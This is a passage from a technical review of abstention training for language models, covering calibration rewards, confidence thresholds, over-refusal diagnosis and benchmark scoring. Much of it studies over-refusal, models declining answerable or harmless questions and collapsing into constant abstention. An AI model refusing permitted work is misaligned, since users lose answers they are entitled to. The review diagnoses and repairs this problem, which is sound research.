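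The test used the mixture of easy and hard questions that had produced the collapse. In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with Qwen2.5-7B ended at 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

In those runs, a small linear layer calculated confidence from the model's internal state after it read the question, so the model didn't state its confidence in words. In the smaller model, that layer was the bottleneck. At first it let through only 47% of a set of questions that the model answers correctly more than nine times in ten. Che and colleagues also cite evidence that stated confidence tracks a model's commitment to an answer more closely than whether the answer is correct, so the remedy may work less well with a number written in the reply. Damani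 and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, since their model did write out its confidence.

### Training for a target named in the prompt

He and colleagues, at ByteDance and two universities, still have the model abstain but let the user choose the confidence threshold. The prompt states a threshold $p$, such as 80%, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is higher. Training uses the scoring rule that *Why language models hallucinate* proposed for test questions, which deducts $p/(1-p)$ points for an error, and varies $p$ from question to question.

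An earlier attempt at this, called Explicit Risk Thresholding, produced models that ignored the target. He and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty whenever a group has only two kinds of outcome. Most groups had one or two kinds, so a wrong answer counted equally against the model at a 10% target and a 90% one.

Removing the division restores the signal, but a few questions with high targets can then dominate training, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at a 90% target and 99 at a 99% target. He and colleagues multiply every reward by $(1-p)^b$, which leaves the threshold unchanged, and raise $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. At a 90% target, the rewards for correct and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9. Abstention fluctuated sharply when $b$ was held at 0, and the model was insensitive to the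 target when $b$ was held at 1.

As the target rose from 10% to 90%, Qwen3-4B's abstentions across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on attempted questions from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a ternary reward or the earlier method hardly changed. On competition mathematics, the 30-billion-parameter model responded to differences of only one percentage point in the target.

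The 81% is still below the requested 90%, and some of the results behind that average were far worse. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average, which implies that it was right on only about 8% of the questions it answered. It would have scored better by always abstaining. The training data contained only mathematics and questions with passages supplied, which may be why the model hadn't learned to recognise when it doesn't know a fact.

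He and colleagues also compared their direct method, in which the model itself decides when to abstain, with a method that trains the model to report its confidence using Damani and colleagues' reward and then applies a cut-off outside the model. Across targets, the confidence-reporting method scored higher for Qwen3-4B (0.235 to 0.214), but the direct method scored higher at 30 billion parameters (0.261 to 0.236). At equal coverage, the larger models' error rates were about the same, so the two methods seem equally good at identifying which questions the model is likely to get wrong. The direct method's advantage was that it could abstain more when the target was strict, whereas the confidence-reporting model gave its confidence only in steps of 10 points.

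### Do open models follow a stated scoring rule?

Moon tested whether 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters follow a confidence threshold without special training for it. Each prompt gave the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, for instance that the model should abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions.

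| Average of 12 checkpoints | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained, rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Abstained, with a line requiring an answer or "I abstain" | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

One line about the format of the reply changed abstention by about 70 percentage points. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than a point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points (95% interval 4.7 to 6.3). The model was mostly reacting to the wording, but an evaluator who saw abstention jump to 91% might conclude that it was following the rule.

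The models declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one checkpoint. A model that followed the threshold and had a stable estimate of its chance of being correct could not do this. Moon concedes that the stated threshold might have changed the models' estimates. But even when the prompt gave the probability that the model's answer was correct, the threshold barely affected whether it answered. On a scale where 0 means the threshold has no effect and 1 means the model follows it exactly, the average was 0.037.

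Applying a confidence cut-off outside the model worked better, at least on familiar questions. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, took the probability it assigned to "true", and corrected that probability using graded answers. The resulting policy answered 46% of questions at the 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It clearly outscored the "I abstain" format at 50%, but its lead at 75% was too small to distinguish from zero. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the policy scored worse at 75% than always abstaining.

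Moon then fine-tuned OLMo 3 to abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an unseen threshold of 30%, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to over 93%. Training on four thresholds made the model's behaviour more orderly, but the short-reply instruction still restored answering. Moon used imitation on about 2,300 questions, while He and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 30,000, so these results don't contradict their success. They suggest testing any threshold-trained model with reworded prompts.

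The results have a narrow scope. The 12 checkpoints come from related recipes, the questions are short and factual, and Moon varied the threshold mainly in one wording. The count of abstentions also depends on the grader, since more than a third of those under the plain rule came after the reply's first sentence. A few larger models behaved differently. OLMo 2 32B scored well above what always abstaining would earn at the 75% threshold, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested at least abstained more as the threshold rose.

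### What each approach costs

A fixed ternary reward is the simplest to use because the finished model either answers or abstains. But the reward is set for only one level of risk, so changing the threshold requires another training run, and training can collapse if answering every question earns a negative average reward.

A model trained to state its confidence can be used with any abstention threshold, and users who want its guess can still see it. Its replies are longer, however. Damani and colleagues' model wrote 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, compared with 92 after ordinary training. Skipping the analysis of uncertainty cut this to 113 but raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, a trade-off many developers would accept. Someone also has to apply the threshold, which will work only as well as the model is calibrated on the questions its users ask.

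Putting a target in the prompt removes the need for a separate rule about when to abstain, but it makes the model's behaviour harder to correct. If a model's stated confidence is 20 points too high on medical questions, a developer can raise the cut-off for those questions the same day. If a model answers too often at a 90% target, the developer can only set a higher target, which may not work, or retrain the model.

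Correcting a model's existing confidence requires graded answers and, in Moon's version, an extra query for each reply, but no change to the model's weights. At a 75% threshold, OLMo 3's policy scored below always abstaining with 100 graded questions, slightly above it with 200, and only a little higher with 2,540.

Training a model to state its confidence, using a Brier term and a larger reward for correctness, looks like the best choice for a model that serves many kinds of user. This method has produced the largest measured gains in calibration, and its errors are the easiest to detect and adjust for. A ternary reward remains reasonable for a narrow service with one known threshold, if the model already answers most of the service's questions correctly. In either case, a developer should set aside a few hundred graded questions from the service itself, because calibration on a public dataset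 may not carry over.

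## Over-refusal: causes, signs and repairs

A trainer whose model declines too many questions needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. Relabelling the training questions, for example, won't help if one sentence in the prompt is making the model cautious.

Some of the correct answers that disappear after abstention training may be lost knowledge, so the first check should be whether the model still knows them. When Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on TriviaQA answers without any abstentions, its correct answers fell from 66.8% to 55.0% and its errors rose by five points. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a two-pass test that can separate lost knowledge from over-refusal. The first pass lets the model decline, and the second repeats the declined questions with an instruction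 to always answer. Questions that the model declines at first and then gets right are over-refusals. A single right answer may be luck, so sampling several is safer.

### Near-identical questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues studied supervised training on questions labelled known or unknown. In their example, a model answers "Chicago" both when asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport and when asked which has Chicago Rockford International Airport. The second answer is wrong (the airport is in Rockford), so two nearly identical questions get opposite labels. The model represents them with similar internal vectors, so training it to abstain on the Rockford question also makes it more likely to abstain on the O'Hare one. Zhu and colleagues call this a static conflict.

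A trainer can look for static conflicts before training. For each question labelled unknown, Zhu and colleagues find the most similar question labelled known, measuring similarity by the cosine between the model's last-layer vectors (1 means two vectors point the same way). They count how many unknown questions have a known neighbour with a similarity above a cut-off such as 0.97.

One repair is to keep only the clearest training examples of each label. For open-ended questions, this involves sampling ten answers and measuring certainty by how similar they are in meaning. Keeping the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest substantially reduces the overlap between the two labels. But it also removes questions that the model gets wrong in the same way every time. The training data then has few examples of abstaining on the model's most consistent mistakes,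 which a user can't detect by asking again.

### Labels that go stale

Training can also make a label wrong. Zhu and colleagues describe a model asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United". It first answers 1, so the trainer labels the question unknown. During training the model starts to produce the correct answer, 3, but the label still trains it to abstain.

Zhu and colleagues find such questions with a rehearsal, in which they briefly fine-tune the model on the questions it knows best and then measure its knowledge again. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the probability of the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below one half. That figure includes small rises, such as from 10% to 12%, so far fewer than 69% may have become known. The repair is to drop any unknown question on which the model did no worse after the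 rehearsal. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem if it grades each response as the model produces it, although Wei and colleagues reintroduced the problem by adding fixed labels to their reward.

### What the two filters achieved

The table gives the shares of correct and wrong answers, and abstentions make up the rest:

| Correct / wrong | Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, MMLU |
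|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.0% / 46.0% | 66.8% / 33.2% | 66.8% / 33.1% |
| Abstention training, no filter | 41.3% / 18.3% | 45.4% / 13.2% | 63.9% / 21.6% |
| With the certainty filter | 45.2% / 20.5% | 49.1% / 18.0% | 57.5% / 15.3% |
| With both filters | 38.5% / 12.9% | 43.5% / 10.9% | 53.3% / 9.6% |

Conflicting labels do not seem to be the main cause of over-refusal, since removing them did not consistently restore correct answers. The certainty filter restored them on TriviaQA but not on MMLU. With both filters, the models gave fewer correct answers than with no filter in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set that Zhu and colleagues report.

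They nevertheless conclude that their method reduces over-refusal, because it does better on a score they designed. That score simplifies to

$$\text{correct} - \text{wrong} \times \frac{\text{correct before training}}{\text{wrong before training}}$$

The penalty for an error is therefore larger for a model that started out better. For Llama 3 on MMLU, the penalty is about 2, and the filters raise the score from 20.4 to 34.0. With a penalty of 1, they would raise it only from 42.3 to 43.7. The filters are useful for a developer who wants fewer errors, but the certainty filter alone is better for recovering lost answers on open-ended questions.

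### Too many abstention examples

Every abstention-trained model in that comparison had four abstentions for each answer in its training data. That ratio could make the stock abstention more likely on every question, no matter which questions the trainer picked.

Over-refusal shows up as a general rise in abstention, including on questions the model knows. Song and colleagues forced their vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, to produce "I don't know" and recorded the phrase's average log-probability per token before and after training with ORPO. It rose by 0.17 on unknown questions and by 0.12 on known ones. The gap between them grew only from 0.08 to 0.13, so most of the change was a greater readiness to abstain on any question. They still take the gap after training as proof that the model recognises its limits.

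The obvious repair is to lower the share of abstentions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested different shares by training four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, replacing between 0% and 50% of them with unanswerable versions. At 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, but held steady for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Over-refusal is only one possible reason for the declines, since the models also saw half as many answerable problems.

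### When abstention disappears

The runs without unanswerable problems failed in the opposite way. Only correct answers earned a reward, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% before training to 8% afterwards.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones restored abstention in three of the four models. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the replacements, for instance by deleting a fact that the solution needs, and answering "I don't know" to them earned 1 point. On a held-out set of such problems, abstention after training was 73% instead of 1% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 75% instead of 0% for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on MATH-500 (500 answerable problems) stayed at 70% for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 43% to 40% for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely changed at 10% and needed 30%, so the right share depends on the model.

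In a manual check, about 87% of o3-mini's rewrites were sound. The rest could teach a model to abstain on solvable problems, but they make up only slightly more than 1% of the training data.

The reward in these runs still encourages guessing on solvable problems that are too hard for the model, because abstaining on them earns no credit. The added problems therefore teach a model to spot defective questions, which is different from recognising gaps in its own knowledge. Shi and colleagues argue that the model learns both, because Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of SelfAware's unanswerable factual questions after training. But they left out SelfAware's answerable questions, and a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%.

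### Surface cues that stand in for ignorance

A model can learn to abstain whenever a question has some feature that its unanswerable training questions happen to share. In UnknownBench, a test set that pairs answerable and unanswerable prompts, many of the unanswerable ones were made by inserting invented words. A model trained on questions like these might learn to decline any question with an unfamiliar name. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared several fine-tuned models on UnknownBench. The model that abstained most caught the most unanswerable questions but had the lowest precision, meaning that a larger share of its abstentions were on answerable questions. To test whether a feature is causing over-refusal, a trainer can change that feature while keeping the required knowledge fixed, for example by asking about a famous person under a little-known birth name that the prompt explains.

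The best evidence on how such cues form comes from safety refusals. The harmful request "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" contains harmless parts, such as asking for help and making a video. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from such training requests and keep the rest. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that had little safety training to refuse the original requests. The model refused 4% of the harmless versions before this training and 100% after it. When the training also gave weight to ordinary helpful examples, the model still refused 71% of the harmless versions, and 45% after they were rewritten to remove most of the content they shared with the original requests.

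Their repair adds the harmless versions to the training data, paired with helpful replies. The table compares 248 of these with about 22,000 general-purpose instructions:

| Llama 3, harmless examples added to safety training | Refused harmless requests (JailbreakBench) | Refused GSM8K problems | Complied with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 10% | 0% | 85.7% |
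| 22,000 general instructions | 96% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 56% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did far better with about a ninetieth of the data, though the model still refused over half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The same approach should work for abstention. If many of the questions the model can't answer are about the birthplaces of obscure chess players, the trainer could add questions with the same wording about famous players whose birthplaces the model gets right. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works.

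### An explicit instruction to abstain

Sometimes the prompt causes over-refusal. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B questions about Australian law, each with a passage from a judgment. They prompted the model to reply "Given context is not sufficient to answer" if the passage didn't contain the answer. Each of 150 test questions appeared once with the right passage and once with a passage from an unrelated document.

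| Abstained | Right passage | Unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 53.2% | 87.3% |
| After DPO | 1.5% | 99.3% |

To find the cause of the needless abstentions, Maniyar and colleagues deleted the instruction. The model then answered almost every question that came with the right passage, so it had already been able to use the passages. With unrelated passages, 79% of its replies were statements like "The context does not provide the specific expenses mentioned in the question". Maniyar and colleagues conclude that the model no longer abstains reliably without the instruction, but these replies are abstentions in different words. If they are counted, deleting that one sentence removed most of the over-refusal and reduced useful abstention by about eight points.

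DPO did better still. Each of 1,918 training questions produced two pairs. With the right passage, the reference answer was the chosen response and the abstention was the rejected one, and an unrelated passage reversed these labels. Because the same abstention sentence was chosen and rejected equally often, the model could lower its loss only by using the passage.

The test was easy, however, because a model can tell that a passage is about a different case without checking whether it answers the question. Franzone and colleagues found that models abstain much less often when the wrong passages are similar in meaning to the right one. The abstention rates also don't show how many answers were correct. With the right passage, similarity to the reference answers rose from 0.85 to 0.91 (1 is a perfect match), but some of that rise comes automatically from replacing abstentions with answers.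 When a search system supplied the passages, DPO and a better search method together raised similarity only from 0.848 to 0.866.

A model can also come to depend on the instruction. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of a model's training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts lacked that instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Developers can detect both problems by running the same questions with and without the instruction, and they should run this test with the exact prompt that users will get.

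### Tasks outside the training set

Abstention that works on the training questions may not carry over to others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention tuning generalises poorly across domains, and the results from Zhu and colleagues include an example. Before training, Llama 3-8B got 40.3% of Natural Questions right and 59.7% wrong. After abstention training on TriviaQA with both filters, it got 19.0% right and 27.5% wrong. It abstained on more than half of the questions, but its precision on the rest was still about 41%, which is about what random abstention would give.

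The model may have been unable to tell which unfamiliar questions it could answer, or training may have damaged its knowledge and it then abstained sensibly. The two-pass test would show which explanation is right. Telling the untrained model to say "I don't know" when unsure gave 31.1% right answers and 38.6% wrong ones, a precision of 45%. This result is a reason to try prompting before training, at least for questions unlike the training set. Llama 2 7B did better, with precision rising from 29% to 41%.

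A transfer test has to include answerable questions, or it will reward over-refusal. Song and colleagues tested their models on blurred photographs and medical images, and counted every abstention as a success. The supervised model scored 95.6% on the photographs, up from 84.3% before training. This scoring is reasonable if nobody could answer the questions, but the medical questions do have answers, and a model that answered some of them correctly would have lost points for doing so.

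### Preference training after supervised training

Song and colleagues also tried to undo the over-refusal that supervised training leaves behind. Their 20,000 preference pairs followed Cheng and colleagues' design, and for unknown questions the rejected response was the wrong answer that the model had given most confidently. These results come from prompts with two worked examples, the setting in which preference training did best:

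| | 13B model, similar questions: correct | Rightly abstained | 7B model, ScienceQA: correct | Rightly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 49.6% | 19.8% | 30.3% | 25.8% |
| Supervised | 27.5% | 39.8% | 24.0% | 35.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 21.4% | 33.9% | 26.2% |
| CPO | 43.7% | 30.3% | 26.8% | 35.8% |
| ORPO | 42.7% | 33.9% | 28.1% | 35.7% |

The models could answer 60% of the similar questions and 50% of those in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions not used in training. On the similar questions, the supervised 13B model abstained on almost every question it couldn't answer, but its correct answers fell by 22 points. ORPO recovered 15 of those points but lost 6 points of correct abstentions. DPO recovered all 22 points but lost nearly all the abstentions that supervised training had added.

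The ScienceQA result is better evidence of a real repair. ORPO gave four points more correct answers than supervised training and the same share of correct abstentions, so the ORPO model must have been better at abstaining on the right questions. A model that only answered more often would have made fewer correct abstentions. CPO shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The size of the gain is uncertain because each method had only one training run, but ORPO is worth trying when supervised training has made a model too cautious.

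### Whether abstention and safety refusals affect each other

Over-refusal in safety training has much in common with the static conflicts described above. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of a refusal while they trained models to refuse harmful requests. This probability rose for both harmful requests and harmless ones with similar wording, such as a question about eliminating jobs at a company. Early in training, it reached about 10% even for a question about how hurricanes form. They traced the shared rise to the strong influence, throughout training, that learning from one kind of request had on the model's responses to the other.

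One repair adds a stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal vectors for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that look risky. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, Qwen2.5-7B then complied with 71% instead of 34%, and its safety score barely changed. Llama 3-8B's compliance rose from 59% to 85%, but its accuracy on one general-knowledge test fell from 45% to 39%.

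Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that the middle layers of Llama 2 7B separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that look risky, but later layers increasingly mix them up. They removed the part of each harmless prompt's training update that overlapped with the main directions of the harmful prompts' updates. Together with a loss that separates the two groups, this raised compliance on OR-Bench's hardest prompts from 26% to 77%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples, 100 of them harmless prompts that look risky, reached 66%. Most of the gain therefore came from having suitable examples, as it did for Xue and colleagues.

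There is also evidence that abstention and safety refusal share internal mechanisms. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something unknowable, such as a fictional person's phone number, another asks for something sensitive, and each of these has an answerable counterpart. Subtracting a model's internal vectors for the answerable prompts from those for the declined ones gives a direction for each kind of refusal. In six models from three families, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. Adding either direction to a model's internal state generally made it decline ordinary questions more often, though the effect was much stronger in Llama than in Gemma.

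The overlap is lopsided. A simple classifier trained to separate sensitive prompts from matched harmless ones was also 80% to 86% accurate at separating unknowable prompts from answerable ones. Training on the second task and testing on the first gave only 58% to 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. If training follows the same pattern, safety training should affect abstention more than abstention training affects safety. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also found partly shared directions, in a comparison that included ambiguous questions.

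Shared directions don't establish that training one behaviour changes the other. Son and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they compared training orders. Models that learned abstention first and safety refusal second kept their general ability and their correct answers. The reverse order gave high safety refusal rates but substantially fewer correct answers. This suggests that the two kinds of training interact, but both orders included both kinds, so the comparison can't show how either kind alone affects the other behaviour, a question Son and colleagues leave to future work. Most of their unknowable prompts also concern things that don't exist, and a model may respond differently to questions about real facts it has never learned.

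Prompting experiments provide some evidence that refusing for safety and abstaining for lack of evidence can vary separately. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) found that an instruction about missing evidence changed how often models declined unanswerable questions about images much more than a safety instruction did.

No one appears to have published a comparison of four copies of the same starting model, trained with abstention data, safety data, both or neither. Such an experiment would test each copy on known and unknown questions, harmful requests, and harmless requests that look risky. Until someone publishes one, a trainer who adds abstention data to a safety-trained model should measure both kinds of over-refusal before and after.

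### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers fall, and the model gets declined questions wrong when forced to answer | Lost knowledge, not over-refusal | Train on the same questions without abstentions and compare |
| The model declines known questions that closely resemble unknown ones | Opposite labels on near-identical questions | For each unknown training question, find the most similar known one |
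| The model declines questions that it could not answer before training but now can | Stale labels | Sample answers again after a short training run |
| Abstention rises everywhere and precision stays flat | Too many abstention examples, or labels from another model | Measure the probability of the abstention text on known questions, then retrain with fewer abstentions |
| Abstentions cluster on certain names, topics or phrasings | A surface cue | Change the cue and keep the required knowledge the same |
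| Abstentions appear or vanish when one sentence of the prompt changes | An explicit instruction | Run the same questions with and without it |
| The model does well on training topics and declines most other questions | Poor transfer | Test known and unknown questions from the new domain, and compare with a prompt alone |
| The model attempts even impossible questions | A reward for correct answers only | Count abstentions during training, then try making 10% of the questions unanswerable |
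| During reinforcement learning, coverage heads towards zero while the reward rises | Collapse into constant abstention | Compare the reward for abstaining with the average reward for answering everything |
| The model cites safety or policy when it declines a harmless question | Safety training | Test harmless prompts with risky wording |

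## Measuring the trained model: benchmarks and scoring

A model that declines every question never hallucinates, so a lower hallucination rate doesn't show that abstention training worked. The score must also count the questions that the model declines but could have answered correctly. Several common scores account for these poorly, and on some published tests a model that always abstained would have outscored every trained model.

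### Combined scores

Let $c$, $w$ and $a$ be the shares of questions that a model gets right, gets wrong and declines. Let $u$ be the share for which abstaining is the right response.

| Score | Formula | Score for always abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | $c + a$ | 100% |
| Truthful rate, or abstention accuracy | $c$ + share rightly declined | $u$ |
| Reliability | $(1-a)(c+a) + a\,c$ | 0 |
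| Penalised accuracy | $c - Lw$ | 0 |
| Abstention precision | rightly declined / all declined | $u$ |
| Abstention recall | rightly declined / (rightly declined + all wrong answers) | 100% |
| Abstention F1 | harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall | $2u/(1+u)$ |

The definitions of truthfulness and reliability come from Xu and colleagues, and the last three come from the survey by Wen and colleagues. A model that always abstains gets a perfect score on truthfulness and recall. It can also outscore other models on the truthful rate and F1 if enough questions call for abstention. For example, under Cheng and colleagues' strict label, only 25% of Natural Questions counted as known to their starting model. Declining every question would have given a truthful rate of about 75%, higher than the 72.3% their best trained model reached.

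Reliability avoids this problem but has another. The formula simplifies to $c + a(1-a)$, so the bonus for abstaining depends only on how often the model abstains, not on which questions it declines. On GSM8K, Llama 2-Chat 7B answered almost every problem and scored 26.2. Had it declined 37.5% of the problems at random, it would have scored about 39. Of the methods Xu and colleagues tried on GSM8K, only their own (41.5) and a vote among ten sampled answers (44.6) scored higher.

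Penalised accuracy is the easiest to interpret, because $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one. A negative score means the model would have scored higher by declining every question. Wen and colleagues call this metric effective reliability when $L = 1$.

These scores all measure a model at a single level of caution, while a risk-coverage curve shows its performance at every level. The curve plots the error rate among answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of questions they cover, as the cut-off moves from high to low. Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right, with 90% confidence in five of the right answers and 20% in its other five answers. A cut-off of 50% gives 50% coverage with no errors, and removing the cut-off gives 100% coverage with a 40% error rate. A model that always abstains can't do well on this measure because it has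 no answers to plot.

The curve also shows whether training beat a simple cut-off. On Xu and colleagues' arithmetic test, Llama without preference training answered 35% of the questions with one cut-off on its token probabilities, and got 40% of those wrong. With another cut-off, it answered 82% and got 54% of those wrong. The preference-trained model answered 44% and got only 27% of those wrong, so its selection of questions to answer was much better than a cut-off on the untrained model's token probabilities could achieve.

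### How the penalty picks the winner

On the same arithmetic test, supervised fine-tuning produced 52.4% right and 37.8% wrong answers. Preference training produced 31.9% and 11.9%. The supervised model has 20.5 points more right answers and 25.9 points more wrong ones, so the two models tie when

$$L = \frac{52.4 - 31.9}{37.8 - 11.9} \approx 0.79$$

| Cost of a wrong answer, $L$ | Supervised | Preference-trained | Always abstaining |
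|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 31.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33.5 | 26.0 | 0 |
| 0.79 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 14.6 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 2 | −23.2 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −61.0 | −3.8 | 0 |

The supervised model does better when the penalty for an error is less than about 0.79 times the credit for a right answer, and the preference-trained model does better above that. Once the penalty exceeds about 2.7 times the credit, declining every question does better than either model. The supervised model scores higher on reliability (61.2 to 56.5), but the preference-trained model scores higher on truthfulness (88.1 to 62.2). Neither metric lets developers set their own penalty for an error.

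The test had 1,000 questions, so the crossover is uncertain. Treating the two results as independent samples puts it between roughly 0.55 and 1.05. The value also doesn't carry over to other tasks. On GSM8K, where the supervised model abstained far more, the preference-trained model scores best when the penalty for an error is less than 0.42 of the credit for a right answer. Above that, always abstaining scores higher than either model.

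### Questions with no right answer

AbstentionBench, from Kirichenko and colleagues, combines 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective interpretations or outdated facts. Replies are free text, so a judge decides which ones abstain. In 2025 they tested 20 models and found that larger models did little better, while training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Those models are no longer current, but the benchmark's varied questions still make it a good test of whether abstention transfers beyond the training set.

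In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask each question in an answerable and an unanswerable version. Their benchmark, ArcticAbstain, has 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research papers on the Arctic. The answerable version lists the correct answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The unanswerable version replaces the correct answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining is the only right response.

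They tested eight models from the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT families. The shares of right and wrong answers below are approximate, because they follow from the published abstention rates and accuracy:

| Model | Right answer listed: right / wrong / abstained | Right answer removed: abstained |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% / 3% / 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% / 19% / 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% / 38% / 6% | 10% |
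| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% / 42% / 0% | 2% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 points across the eight models. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol picked the right answer 58% of the time, and when that answer was removed, it almost always picked a wrong one. Even Astra, whose abstention rose the most, switched to a wrong answer on about two thirds of the questions it had answered correctly.

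Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as false whenever the right answer is among the listed options. But the questions are obscure, and abstaining may be the better response when a model would probably answer wrongly. When the right answer was listed and Astra attempted the question, it was correct about nine times in ten, so at least some of the abstentions behind its 63% false-abstention rate seem appropriate.

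Astra had the best abstention F1, 0.618, but a model that always abstained would have scored 0.67 and come second on abstention accuracy, with 0.50 to Astra's 0.541. The difference between the two versions of a question is therefore more useful, since a model can't raise it by abstaining more on everything. The benchmark is small, and no expert in the field has reviewed its questions.

### Tests of factual recall

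SimpleQA's grading separates unattempted questions from right and wrong answers, so it suits scoring that penalises wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had failed in screening. The questions are therefore harder than the benchmark's name suggests, and a hallucination rate on SimpleQA is a poor measure of how often ordinary users see errors. A Google spokesperson also objected that the benchmark contains incorrect information.

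Google has since derived its own version, SimpleQA Verified. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's figures, gives 70.2% correct for Claude Mythos Preview. That figure doesn't show how many of the other 29.8% were abstentions and how many were errors. The digest does report the share of wrong answers on ECLeKTic, a test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 12.1%.

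AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of short questions about business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. Artificial Analysis, the independent testing company that owns it, released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. The new version reports accuracy, a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) and a hallucination rate. This hallucination rate divides wrong answers by the questions the model didn't get right, whereas the one used so far divides them by all questions.

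Gemini 4 Carbon leads on net score with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate. The published figures determine the rest of the table:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

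Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 of the credit for a right one. Answering more questions correctly and recognizing when to abstain are separate abilities here, so both columns matter to users who care about errors.

Frontier models have improved quickly on this test. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led with a hallucination rate of 88%. On Artificial Analysis's 2026 leaderboard for the first version, GPT-5.5 got 57% right with a net score of 20, which implies 37% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about the same share right and 5% wrong, but on a set from which Artificial Analysis has removed the questions that had become too easy.

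The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself. On another leaderboard for the first version, Artificial Analysis ranked MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first, with a rate of 1%. It presumably declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly, and a model that small can't answer many correctly. On the current version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it isn't in the top three on net score, so it got no more than about 49% of the questions right.

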